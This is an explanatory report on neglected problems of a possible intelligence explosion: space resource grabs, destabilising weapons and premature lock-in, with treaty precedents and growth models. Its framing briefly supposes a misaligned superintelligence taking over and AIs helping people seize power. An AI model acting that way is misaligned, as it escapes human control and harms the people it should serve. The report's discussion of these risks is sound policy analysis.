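# Space resources, new weapons and premature lock-in as neglected problems of an intelligence explosion

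## The intelligence explosion and three problems it would bring forward

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, sustained rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that begins once AI does most of the research that improves AI. It hasn't happened, and people who study the idea disagree about whether it will. The argument for it is that a company can run many copies of a competent AI researcher, which it can't do with a human one, and can set the copies to work on their own successor. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI governance research group GovAI, thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. Years of AI progress might then fit into months or less.

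This literature often refers to two milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work.

Much of the worry about an intelligence explosion concerns AI takeover, the danger that the AI itself escapes human control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that the world would also have to make other decisions very quickly, with little chance to reverse them. People would have to decide who gets the resources of space. New weapons could upset the military balance, and the early holders of advanced AI might be able to make their institutions or values permanent.

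### From better AI to more factories

In its simplest version, an intelligence explosion comes from software improvements alone. AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI researchers, which find better algorithms still, all without more chips. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research. It speeds up if, over many doublings, each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. If each round of improvement yields less than the one before, progress peters out. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the photocopier as an example of the second case. The Xerox 914 of 1959 saved researchers, including Xerox's own staff, trips to the library. This very slightly sped up research on photocopiers, but did not set off accelerating progress. They put the odds of an accelerating software feedback loop at roughly even.

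In an abstract listed in Forethought's *Our research*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth cannot head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time needed to go once around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a new AI system from scratch currently takes months. Ord's mathematics also allows for growth that is faster than exponential but does not head towards infinity at a fixed date, and such growth would still be disruptive.

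If the same AI researchers turn to materials, biology or weapons, the result is a technology explosion, a large speed-up of technological progress in general. Progress in robotics could then start an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast because robots and AI can build more robots, factories and power plants. Today machines need workers to run them, so a country that keeps adding machines without adding workers soon gains little. Robots that could do the workers' jobs would remove that limit.

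MacAskill and Moorhouse give two rough calculations of how fast the expansion could be. In the first, an automated factory takes two years to build another, and three-quarters of all such factories spend their time copying themselves. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half years. In the second, a $100,000 robot costs $25,000 a year to run and works five times the hours of an employee paid $50,000 a year, so it pays for itself in under six months. The second calculation assumes wages stay at today's level, but large numbers of robots would lower the price of the work they do, so it describes the start of the expansion better than the middle.

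More industry would also mean more chips and electricity for AI, which would speed up the intelligence explosion. Most of the problems on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list could arise from the technology explosion alone. Industrial growth matters most for off-world resources (energy, matter and positions beyond Earth) and for the size of arsenals.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is more likely than not that a century of developments will be compressed into a decade, beginning soon after AI matches human researchers. If the years 1925 to 2025 had been compressed that much, about three months would have separated the launch of the Manhattan Project from Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Human brains and parliamentary timetables would not speed up to match, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see that mismatch as the danger.

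The estimate uses a standard economic model of research, in which the yearly growth rate of technology equals α × S^λ × A^(−β). S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for duplicated work, so a hundred times as many researchers in one year get only about thirty times as much done. The exponent β, set at 2.4, reflects that easy ideas tend to be found first, so each advance takes more effort than the last. With the number of researchers growing 4% a year, roughly the average of the past century, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

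Raising the rate of progress tenfold at once would require research effort to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Effort would then have to grow 40% a year instead of 4% to hold that rate while ideas get harder to find, which would multiply it by a further 29 over ten years. In total, effort would rise about 620-fold. Without the initial jump, it would have to double roughly every year.

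The conservative projection of AI's contribution assumes that training runs stop growing, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running AI doubles yearly. This gives fivefold growth a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. (One sentence of the paper says "ten billion-fold" for the conservative case, which doesn't match its own table.) In the model, ten-million-fold growth yields more than 300 years of ordinary progress in ten years. The aggressive projection, which assumes a working software loop, reaches hundred-trillion-fold growth.

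Research requires more than thinking. Human drug trials take as long as bodies take to respond, and laboratories and pilot plants cost money. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by giving cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 in research and everything physical a weight of 0.3, then holding the physical part fixed. With those weights, the required rise in cognitive effort is about 7,400-fold, though they allow for 10,000-fold. A ten-million-fold rise would far exceed both figures.

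But the form of the equation matters more than the weights. Their equation lets enough thinking make up for any shortage of laboratories. In a footnote that credits the economist Phil Trammell, they try a less generous version, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort because researchers run out of work they can do in parallel. In that version, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is above the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up, but they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once ideas also get harder to find. The 19.6% figure also assumes that the whole increase arrives on the first day. If the increase is spread evenly over the decade, growth averages about 10.6% a year, which amounts to about seventy years of progress in ten.

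Those who expect a large acceleration reply that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could raise the average rate of progress. AI could also mine existing data and plan each scarce experiment more carefully than any human team can, and investors would have strong reasons to build more laboratories. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, has already produced more than 200 million predictions of protein structure, though experiments still reveal things about proteins that it doesn't. These arguments make a large acceleration plausible under quite different assumptions, but the tenfold figure depends on how well thinking substitutes for experiment, which nobody has measured at close to this scale. An average across fields also hides what matters most for space and weapons, because even a century's worth of progress in mathematics would not be enough by itself to launch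 a factory or a missile.

### How far AI research had automated itself by late 2026

Some evidence now supports the premise, most of it from the AI companies themselves. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the AI company Anthropic's own measure of how much of its research its Claude models lead. GovAI gives the share as 1% five months earlier, and cites OpenAI's report that its systems routinely finish research tasks that would take staff days. In August Anthropic still held that its models had not sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In November METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, reported a less reassuring result after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR found that Anthropic was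 improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and credited about 80% of the speed-up to AI's own help. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) lists further limits, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real gain, and that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. Forecasts still differ widely. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued the sceptic's case in September, before METR reported. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030 and plausibly in 2027, though earlier in the year he thought it was most of a decade away. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*,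 puts the odds of full automation of AI research in 2027 somewhat below even. Even a confirmed doubling in the pace of AI would fall well short of a tenfold acceleration in technology at large.

### What makes a challenge "grand"

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenge" only for a development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. On their scale, 0% is immediate, painless human extinction and 100% is a civilisation of perfectly moral people working together.

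The better-known term is existential risk, which Ord defines as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A grand challenge can be much smaller. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources. Suppose that value is proportional to resources and that the regime's share is worth nothing. A decision that changes the chance of the seizure by ten percentage points then changes expected value by exactly 0.1%, which is enough to qualify as a grand challenge, though hardly anyone would call it an existential risk. The definition also takes into account how likely outcomes are, whereas Ord's depends on whether they remain possible. If a revolution could overthrow a global dictatorship but is very unlikely to happen, humanity's potential is intact in principle, but most of the expected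 value is lost. People can use the concept without caring about the distant future, since the same test applies to the value of the next few decades.

The threshold is low, and nobody can measure against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not work out the figure for any item on their list, so a place on it is a matter of judgement. The list takes in:

- AI takeover
- highly destructive technologies
- mechanisms that concentrate power
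- mechanisms that lock in values
- AI agents and the moral status of digital minds
- space governance
- new competitive pressures
- disruption of the way societies reason
- the opportunity to share out great abundance
- whatever nobody has thought of yet

Space, weapons and lock-in belong together because in each of them a short lead could become a lasting one. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Much also depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack something with those needed to defend it. A new weapon can overturn an order that had looked stable if attack is easy, while easy defence may let whoever first takes a territory, possibly even a star system, keep it. Lock-in, loosely, is the point after which such an outcome is largely settled. MacAskill and Moorhouse want work on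 all three to start early, partly because some chances to influence the outcome may pass before superintelligence can help.

### Whether anyone is already working on them

At first, it seems odd to call these problems neglected. Governments and universities have worked on nuclear strategy since 1945, and the main space treaty dates from 1967. *Space governance*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance. It also says that many aspects of the subject are significantly less neglected than the organisation's other priority problems.

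According to the same profile, fewer than five people research space governance from a longtermist perspective, which focuses on the very long-run future, and together they amount to perhaps one full-time equivalent. This is the most specific figure in the debate, but the profile first appeared in 2022, and longtermists do not necessarily assume the very fast AI progress at issue here. Fin Moorhouse wrote the profile and also co-wrote the paper that makes the case for neglect, so the two sources are not independent. Research that assumes very fast AI progress has grown since 2022. Forethought, which also publishes MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, lists 83 pieces of research, including studies of whether a first mover could shut others out of space and of how to police probes sent to other stars.

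Nobody seems to have published a comparable headcount for new weapons or for lock-in, so the evidence there is indirect. The topic archive at 80,000 Hours has eight items on space governance, six of them podcasts, compared with 36 on nuclear war and 194 on AI, and it has no separate heading for lock-in. These counts reflect little more than one organisation's editorial choices. The footnotes in MacAskill and Moorhouse are better evidence. They cite one essay for an extended discussion of lock-in, and say they know of no canonical treatment of whether war between star systems would favour the defender. They also name bioweapons among the few risks that already dominate discussion of an intelligence explosion, so the neglected part of the weapons problem would have to be narrower, such as how nuclear deterrence would be affected if several new military technologies arrived within a few years.

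*Space governance is not a cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that if a particular set of skills is enough to make a cause, human resources should be one too. The objection has some force, since any topic looks neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. The remaining gap is in the assumptions that existing specialists and forecasters make. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that the private space industry, worth just over $300 billion, could pass $1 trillion by 2040. An industry that doubled every two and a half years, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's factory example, would grow sixteenfold in a decade, and laws written with the bank's forecast in mind would have to govern it.

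## Which problems can be left until advanced AI can help

A problem can be neglected and still be one that can wait. If AI will soon do centuries of research in a decade, people might do better to leave space law and arms control until it can help, and spend the years before then making the AI safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this as a general policy, but they first set out the case for it, which has four steps:

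1. The other problems will arise only after superintelligence exists.
2. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, meaning that it pursues harmful goals its makers did not intend, it will take over, and earlier decisions about space or weapons won't matter.
3. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the other problems.
4. So alignment is the only problem that needs work now.

They think some problems can be left until advanced AI can help. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand today mainly helps patients who need a drug before that happens.

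Work that pays off only if humans stay in control should be discounted by the chance of an AI takeover. Someone who puts that chance at 60% should count such work at 40% of its full value, and someone who puts it at 1% should count it at 99%. These two people disagree enormously about AI, but their valuations of the work differ by a factor of only about 2.5. At a 90% chance of takeover, the work keeps only 10% of its value. Someone who thinks the only way to avoid takeover is never to build superintelligence has little reason to plan for what comes after it.

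The step about aligned AI assumes that people who can use it to solve a problem will do so. Alignment usually means that an AI does what its operators want. Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, points out that people can find the right answer without acting on it. By his account, nearly all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. A superintelligence might work out a fair way to divide the asteroids, but its operators would still have to want a fair division.

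### When waiting costs something

Some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to help with them. Designing a new weapon or staging a coup may take much less than superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the danger of humans seizing power to come before that of AI takeover, because an AI-driven takeover is easier when the AIs are helping willing people who already have some power. This kind of lock-in is the clearest example of a problem that can't be left until later, because a group that succeeded would control any later superintelligence and nobody else could use it to restore the balance.

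Only some weapons problems can wait for advanced AI. Drone swarms and engineered pathogens could arrive early, whereas nuclear arsenals many times today's size would require the industrial explosion first, and by then governments could have much better advice. Probes to other stars would come later still. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like an international agreement to delay settlement probes further, until people have had time to think, with superintelligent help, about how to govern them.

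A problem that arises late may still need to be addressed early. Governments are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how large a drone army a country later builds. In space, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027, based on a UN planning paper and on private correspondence with senior international civil servants that outsiders can't check. A decision about who may mine an asteroid could set a precedent for far larger claims. Limits on power are easier to agree on before people can tell who stands to gain, so the deadline for preventing lock-in is when that becomes clear.

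Institutions also take years to build, and faster thinking can't speed up every step. Governments have to consult each other, legislatures have to ratify, and an inspectorate has to hire and train people. Politicians and company heads usually stay in post for years, so whoever is in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken the job well before anyone saw it coming. A minister who has to decide quickly about missile defence, or about property on the Moon, will rely partly on what they already know. AI could speed some of this up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that bargain with full knowledge of each side's secrets, report the deal and forget the rest. But rival governments would have to trust these delegates before using them, and building that trust could also take years.

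Early work can also change who gets good advice from AI, and when. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in early 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful models open to the general public. An arms-control office in that position might have to work without AI help while weapons designers had it. During an intelligence explosion, getting access a few months earlier could mean a great deal more useful advice. Fixing procurement rules, gathering data and writing well-defined questions may therefore be more useful than answering the questions by hand. Access also matters for lock-in, because a small group would be hard to hold to account if only its members had superintelligent advisers. People who favour deferral should care most about access, because their plan depends on decision-makers having the advice and listening to it.

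Dickens also expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, because nobody knows how to judge philosophy well enough to train AI on it. By default, then, the intelligence explosion would begin before anyone had settled the ethical questions. A commenter on his post, calebp, replied that very powerful AI would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people are, even if it were better still at other things. They could both be right, since calebp is describing how good AI eventually becomes and Dickens is worried about the period before that.

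MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the test to their own list and would defer most work on nanotechnology, which includes machines that could build almost any stable structure atom by atom, and on technology for reshaping human preferences. They expect both to come late in the technology explosion and see limited value in preparing now, though they want at least a few people to become experts in case either affects a more urgent problem. Deferring this work would set aside part of two of this report's subjects, because they count the atomic machines among destructive technologies and preference-shaping among the ways to lock in values. The timing is also a guess, and nanotechnology could come sooner. They describe synthetic biology as one possible route to the atomic machines, and biologists are already learning to engineer some of the parts.

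### Whether early rules last

The case for meeting early deadlines depends on early rules surviving until they matter. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted almost sixty years, but for most of that time hardly anyone could have profited from breaking it. Agreements on Antarctica, the seabed and weapons are better evidence of how well rules last once a technology works or there is money to be made.

#### Antarctica

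Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959, and it came into force in 1961, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020). Seven of the twelve claimed parts of the continent, and three of the claims overlapped. Under the treaty, the claimants set the dispute aside without giving up their claims, and all twelve countries agreed to use Antarctica for peaceful purposes only. The treaty did not cover minerals. Much of the continent was unexplored, nobody could mine it yet, and a wider agreement would have been harder to reach.

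By the early 1980s geologists had identified many minerals in Antarctica and mining technology had improved. The Antarctic Treaty's members spent six years negotiating a convention to regulate mining, and concluded it in June 1988. It could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim joined, and in 1989 Australia and France refused. The members then banned mining altogether in the Madrid Protocol, which they signed on 4 October 1991 and which came into force in 1998, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2013).

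The ban on mining in Antarctica has no time limit, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, but from 2048 any voting member can call a conference to review it. Lifting the ban would still require binding rules for mining and ratification by three-quarters of the voting members, including every country that had a vote in 1991. If the members adopt a change and it has not taken effect within three years, any of them may leave the protocol.

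These rules have held so far, but no member has had to give up a profitable mine. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), a commentary from the Warsaw research centre OSW, suggests that China may turn to Antarctic minerals after 2048. Russia claims credit for most of the marine surveys of East Antarctica's potential 70 billion tons of oil and gas, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025).

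The Antarctic Treaty's members decide by consensus, which helps explain why its rules last but also makes them hard to improve. In 2005 they adopted an annex on who pays for environmental emergencies, but twenty years later too few had approved it for it to take effect, Daily Maverick reports. China and Russia blocked stronger protection for emperor penguins in May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026). Heath (2026) reported in November, in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, that the region's marine conservation body had gone a tenth year in a row without creating a new reserve.

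#### The deep seabed

The deep seabed is probably the closest parallel to the asteroids, because it also lies outside every country's territory. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the world treat it as the common heritage of mankind. Scientists had described vast fields of nodules, potato-sized lumps containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, and many people expected mining to start soon.

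Negotiators drafted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982. Under it, an international authority would license seabed mining, limit production and run its own mining enterprise. Private firms would have to sell their technology to that enterprise. The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany declined to sign it.

Metal prices then fell and the mining boom didn't come. The convention was due to take effect in November 1994, but almost all the countries that had ratified it were developing ones. That July, governments agreed to drop the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, and to guarantee the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined. Germany, Japan, France, China, Britain and Russia all joined between 1994 and 1997.

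The United States still stayed out. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one within a week.

The early negotiators got the economics wrong, and the terms that would have cost rich countries the most were later dropped to bring those countries in. The seabed authority still exists, and so does the principle that no state may claim the deep seabed. This precedent suggests that an early agreement on space is more likely to leave a shared institution in place than to settle who gets what.

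#### Blinding lasers

Governments banned blinding lasers when the technology was already close to use. By 1995 a Chinese company was marketing a portable laser that could injure eyes, and the US Army was developing its own laser weapon. On 13 October 1995 states adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, and it came into force in July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had campaigned for it, called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest that armies had not yet used in battle.

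Nobody has documented widespread use of blinding laser weapons since they were banned, so the ban seems to have held even though the technology worked. But the ban is narrow, and armies kept the uses of lasers they valued more. They may still use lasers to find ranges, dazzle people temporarily or disable sensors, even if someone occasionally goes blind as a result. Armies would have to give up much more under a ban on a weapon that could decide a war.

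#### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for controlling nuclear weapons to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how soon it would have a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it might take as long as twenty years, while many scientists expected about five.

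The Soviet government wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members approved the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Supporters of early action could say that 1946 was already too late to negotiate, because the United States had the weapon and the Soviet Union had a crash programme to catch up. They may be right, but it is hard to see when would have been better. Before August 1945 the American project was secret, and few people outside it knew there was anything to negotiate about.

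#### What made the difference

Four well-known cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that a rule's age matters less than how much the strongest parties have to give up once the technology or the profit becomes real. The countries in Antarctica gave up mining they couldn't yet do, and armies gave up a laser weapon they didn't need. Rich countries refused to pay what the original seabed terms required, and Stalin wouldn't give up the bomb.

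Renouncing off-world resources requires little sacrifice now but could require a very large one later. A rule about them might therefore be as easy to make as the Antarctic Treaty but later come under more strain than the seabed convention ever has. A treaty on a weapon that offered a decisive strategic advantage would probably face the same difficulty as Baruch's plan from the start. The Antarctic voting rules show that people can already lock in a decision for decades without AI's help.

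### Whether later research will swamp today's

If research effort grows even roughly as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse project, a few dozen people writing papers now would add almost nothing to the total. Yarrow Bouchard made this point in a comment on *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, Bentham's Bulldog's (2025) summary of their paper. In Bouchard's example, AGI arrives in ten years and makes progress ten times as fast. Ten years of work on space governance would then take one year, so people who waited would have their answer in year eleven instead of year ten. Bouchard asks why the subject can't wait that long, and why anyone would choose it over drought-resistant crops or copyright reform.

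A lot can change in a year if technology advances by a decade's worth in that time. Still, some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's own figures support Bouchard. In their example of factories that build factories, the number of factories grows by only about a third in a year, which doesn't seem enough to settle who owns the Solar System.

The better reply is that the calculation treats governance as if it were all research. The seabed conference lasted nine years, most of them spent getting governments to agree. If progress were ten times faster than usual, nine years would bring ninety years' worth of new technology. AI might shorten the talks, but relying on that assumes governments will let it.

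Another commenter in the same discussion, JordanStone, who said they had applied for a job at Forethought, listed conditions that even a very capable AI would face. Some states and companies would already hold the launch sites, the fuel depots and the best positions on the Moon. Military systems would be in orbit, and AI would have to work through existing institutions. JordanStone thinks early work on space matters most if AGI comes nearer 2060 than 2030, because a space mining industry could develop first. This counts against the usual case for urgency, because if AGI comes by 2030, nobody is likely to have a large industry on the Moon before then.

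Bouchard answered that if AGI locks in such advantages, it will also lock in everything else, from dictatorships to class differences, and nobody can correct all of that in ten years. Bouchard thought it would make more sense to work on the AI that causes the lock-in. This is a fair objection to a long list of things to repair before AGI, but it is weaker against a short list of things that nobody owns yet, because it is easier to agree on how to share an asteroid before anyone is mining it.

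*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) had already examined the general question of when to do such work. Ord argued that the further off a danger is, the more likely people are to study the wrong one or struggle with work that later tools would make easy, a problem he compared to nearsightedness. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

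Ord also described work that benefits from an early start. Changing direction and providing training that lasts are both worth more the sooner they happen, and early recruits can bring in others. Some research has to go through stages in order, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start, though Ord was least sure of this reason. He guessed that an hour spent on growth or on choosing a better direction could be worth ten times as much early on.

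Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. If only a few years remain, people can see the problems more clearly than they could in 2014, so doing specific research early is less of a disadvantage. Recruitment is less useful because its effects have less time to compound. By Ord's reasoning, the most useful work is still research that changes what other people do, such as finding out which deadlines are real and which problems can safely wait.

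Dickens is more pessimistic and expects direct research to fail whether or not later AI research dwarfs it. He argues that the problems resemble philosophical ones that people have made little progress on in 300 years, and that failure on any one of them could be a catastrophe. He thinks a pause in frontier AI development is the best answer, though he doubts that one is achievable or would necessarily help. One researcher who commented on his post also wanted a pause but had no idea how to help bring one about, whereas they knew of some steps that might reduce concentration of power. Dickens's argument is strongest for questions of ethics. People can write a treaty without first resolving moral philosophy, and negotiators agreed on the Antarctic Treaty without settling who owned Antarctica.

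### Whether anyone would obey, and what there is to do

A country or company with superintelligence might simply ignore rules that weaker parties wrote years before. The American approach to the seabed shows that a powerful state can stay outside a regime that nearly everyone else has joined. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if a grab for resources plainly breaks international law, other countries are more likely to intervene while they still can. The rule is therefore useful only if it prompts them to act before the leader is too strong to stop.

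Carson Ezell, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum to similar doubts about space governance, thinks there is a high probability that specific space regulations made before AGI won't matter much. But he expects some of the framework to survive, and he puts more weight on the values of the leading space powers and on coordination methods that could be scaled up later. He also suggests using space to try out forms of governance that people might then apply to AI. For that to work, space rules would have to produce clear results before decisions about AI have to be made, and the seabed regime took 27 years to get from Pardo's speech to its revised form.

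Bouchard's remaining complaint is that the agenda offers little anyone can act on beyond ordinary AI safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse do have proposals. For space, they suggest requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System, and limiting resource grabs only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries might accept a conditional limit because it would not restrict them today.

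Whether the 1% trigger would leave enough time depends on how fast the space economy grew after that. If it doubled every two and a half years and Earth's economy stood still, it would take more than sixteen years to go from 1% to parity, which is enough time for negotiations as long as the seabed conference. If it doubled every year, it would take less than seven.

To guard against lock-in, MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to share the data centres and the chip supply chain, and AI companies to decide in advance what a model should do if a president orders it to act against the constitution. Companies can write that rule now, whatever happens to treaties. On weapons, their most concrete measures are defences against pathogens, such as germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors and stockpiles of protective equipment. They propose nothing as specific for missile defence or much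 larger nuclear arsenals, so Bouchard's complaint is stronger there.

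## Whether the first to industrialise the Solar System could outgrow everyone else

A limit on resource grabs in space is worth negotiating only if a grab could do lasting harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could. A country or company with a temporary lead in AI and robotics could build mines, factories and solar collectors beyond Earth before anyone else could. It would be taking unused resources, so it would not have to attack anyone or make anyone poorer. But its industry could grow so much larger than everyone else's that it dominated them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and is still powerful largely because of that land.

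Russia took land where people already lived, and fought many of them for it. The argument about space relies on growth alone, so it holds only if off-world resources are vastly larger than Earth's and an early lead lasts long enough for one actor to take most of them.

### How much room is left on Earth

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth receives roughly one part in 2.2 billion of it. (MacAskill and Moorhouse write "two-billionths", which is about four times too high but doesn't affect their argument.) People use about 20 trillion watts, equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Energy use would have to double about 13 times to equal all of that sunlight, and another 31 times to equal the Sun's whole output.

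Heat would become a problem well before the thirteenth doubling. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and energy from coal, uranium or fusion adds heat beyond what sunlight brings. A hundredfold rise in energy from such sources, which is fewer than seven doublings away, would add about 4 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. That is comparable to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate about 25°C of warming if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth. With standard values, their formula gives nearer 37°C, or 27°C if the plants produced half as much power as the sunlight Earth absorbs.

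Solar power on the ground mostly avoids this, because the sunlight would have warmed the surface anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a hundredfold rise would need the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts. But their calculation assumes 500 watts of sunlight per square metre and no conversion losses. With a more realistic average of 200 watts, and panels that convert a fifth of it, the area is about 50 million square kilometres, a third of all the land on Earth. They also calculate that their version would need 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times all known and estimated deposits, though ordinary rock contains far more at low concentrations.

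Earth therefore has room for industry to double perhaps seven times before heat or land becomes a serious constraint, and a few more times for anyone willing to accept the damage. If industry doubled every two and a half years, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's factory example, it would grow a hundredfold in about 17 years. Until then, it could still expand into deserts and oceans, which are much easier to reach than space.

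### How a small lead could widen

If two economies each grow 3% a year, the one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. But if growth itself keeps speeding up, the leader can pull further ahead, as a toy model from MacAskill and Moorhouse shows. The follower's output after t years is e^(t²). The leader is one year ahead on the same curve, so its output is e^((t+1)²), which is e^(2t+1) times the follower's. The leader is about 20 times as large after one year, 150 times after two and 1,100 times after three.

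The follower stays a year behind, but the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's widens because each year of growth multiplies output by more than the last. This result depends on extraordinarily fast growth. In this model, the follower's output is doubling every four months by the end of the first year and every two months by the end of the second. If growth settles at a steady rate, the ratio stops widening, and its size depends on how many times output doubles in a period as long as the lead.

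| Doubling time | Time to a hundredfold rise in energy use | Time to use the Sun's whole output | Advantage from a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 17 years | 110 years | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 7 years | 44 years | 2 times |
| 1 month | 7 months | 3.7 years | 4,096 times |

The one-year figure is Tom Davidson's estimate of how long physical capital (machines, factories and buildings) would take to double soon after AGI, which he cites in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The one-month figure is roughly the doubling time he calculates a single company would need to overtake everyone else. If it acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it monthly for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion the rest of the world owns. Davidson originally thought growth that fast was unlikely right after AGI,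 but later found it more plausible if a burst of software progress came first.

Even a very large ratio may not last. Both sides in the toy model are on the same curve, so if the leader hits a limit and stops growing, the follower catches up a year later. A leader that starts from today's world energy use reaches the Sun's whole output after about five and a half years, when the follower has less than one part in 20,000 of that. But if the leader has occupied everything by then, the follower has no room left to grow. Davidson similarly argues that seizing space resources could make one country's temporary lead permanent, even if each country took only a share in proportion to its economy.

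### What trade and imitation do to the lead

In Davidson's version of the model, a country's growth depends on its own output. More output pays for more robots and AI, which produce still more output, so larger economies grow faster. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much. If they are right, larger economies would not start to outgrow smaller ones in this way.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster. A country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the others without trading with them. Davidson thinks America could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose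 eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 73%, close to the 70% he gives. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

Cutting off trade would also hurt the country that did it. No country can make advanced chips by itself, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about chip-making machines. Davidson imagines a break that temporarily cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader whose economy was doubling every year, or every week, might think the loss worthwhile.

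Davidson is less sure how to account for imitation. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century because they could adopt existing technology, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. American AI would also be most valuable when combined with the factories and workers of other countries. If it helped a German factory make robots, those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of allies that extends today's export controls on chips.

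A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects imitation to fade once AIs do the research, because no human would know the important secrets and foreign spies would have nobody to recruit. That might protect a design, but a rival that gets hold of a chip or robot can reverse-engineer it, as Davidson says.

### Whether the contest would be over before anyone left Earth

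If a leader can outgrow everyone else while still on Earth, it may not need the asteroids. Davidson raised this with Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, and guessed that Earth has room for so much growth that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage without going to space.

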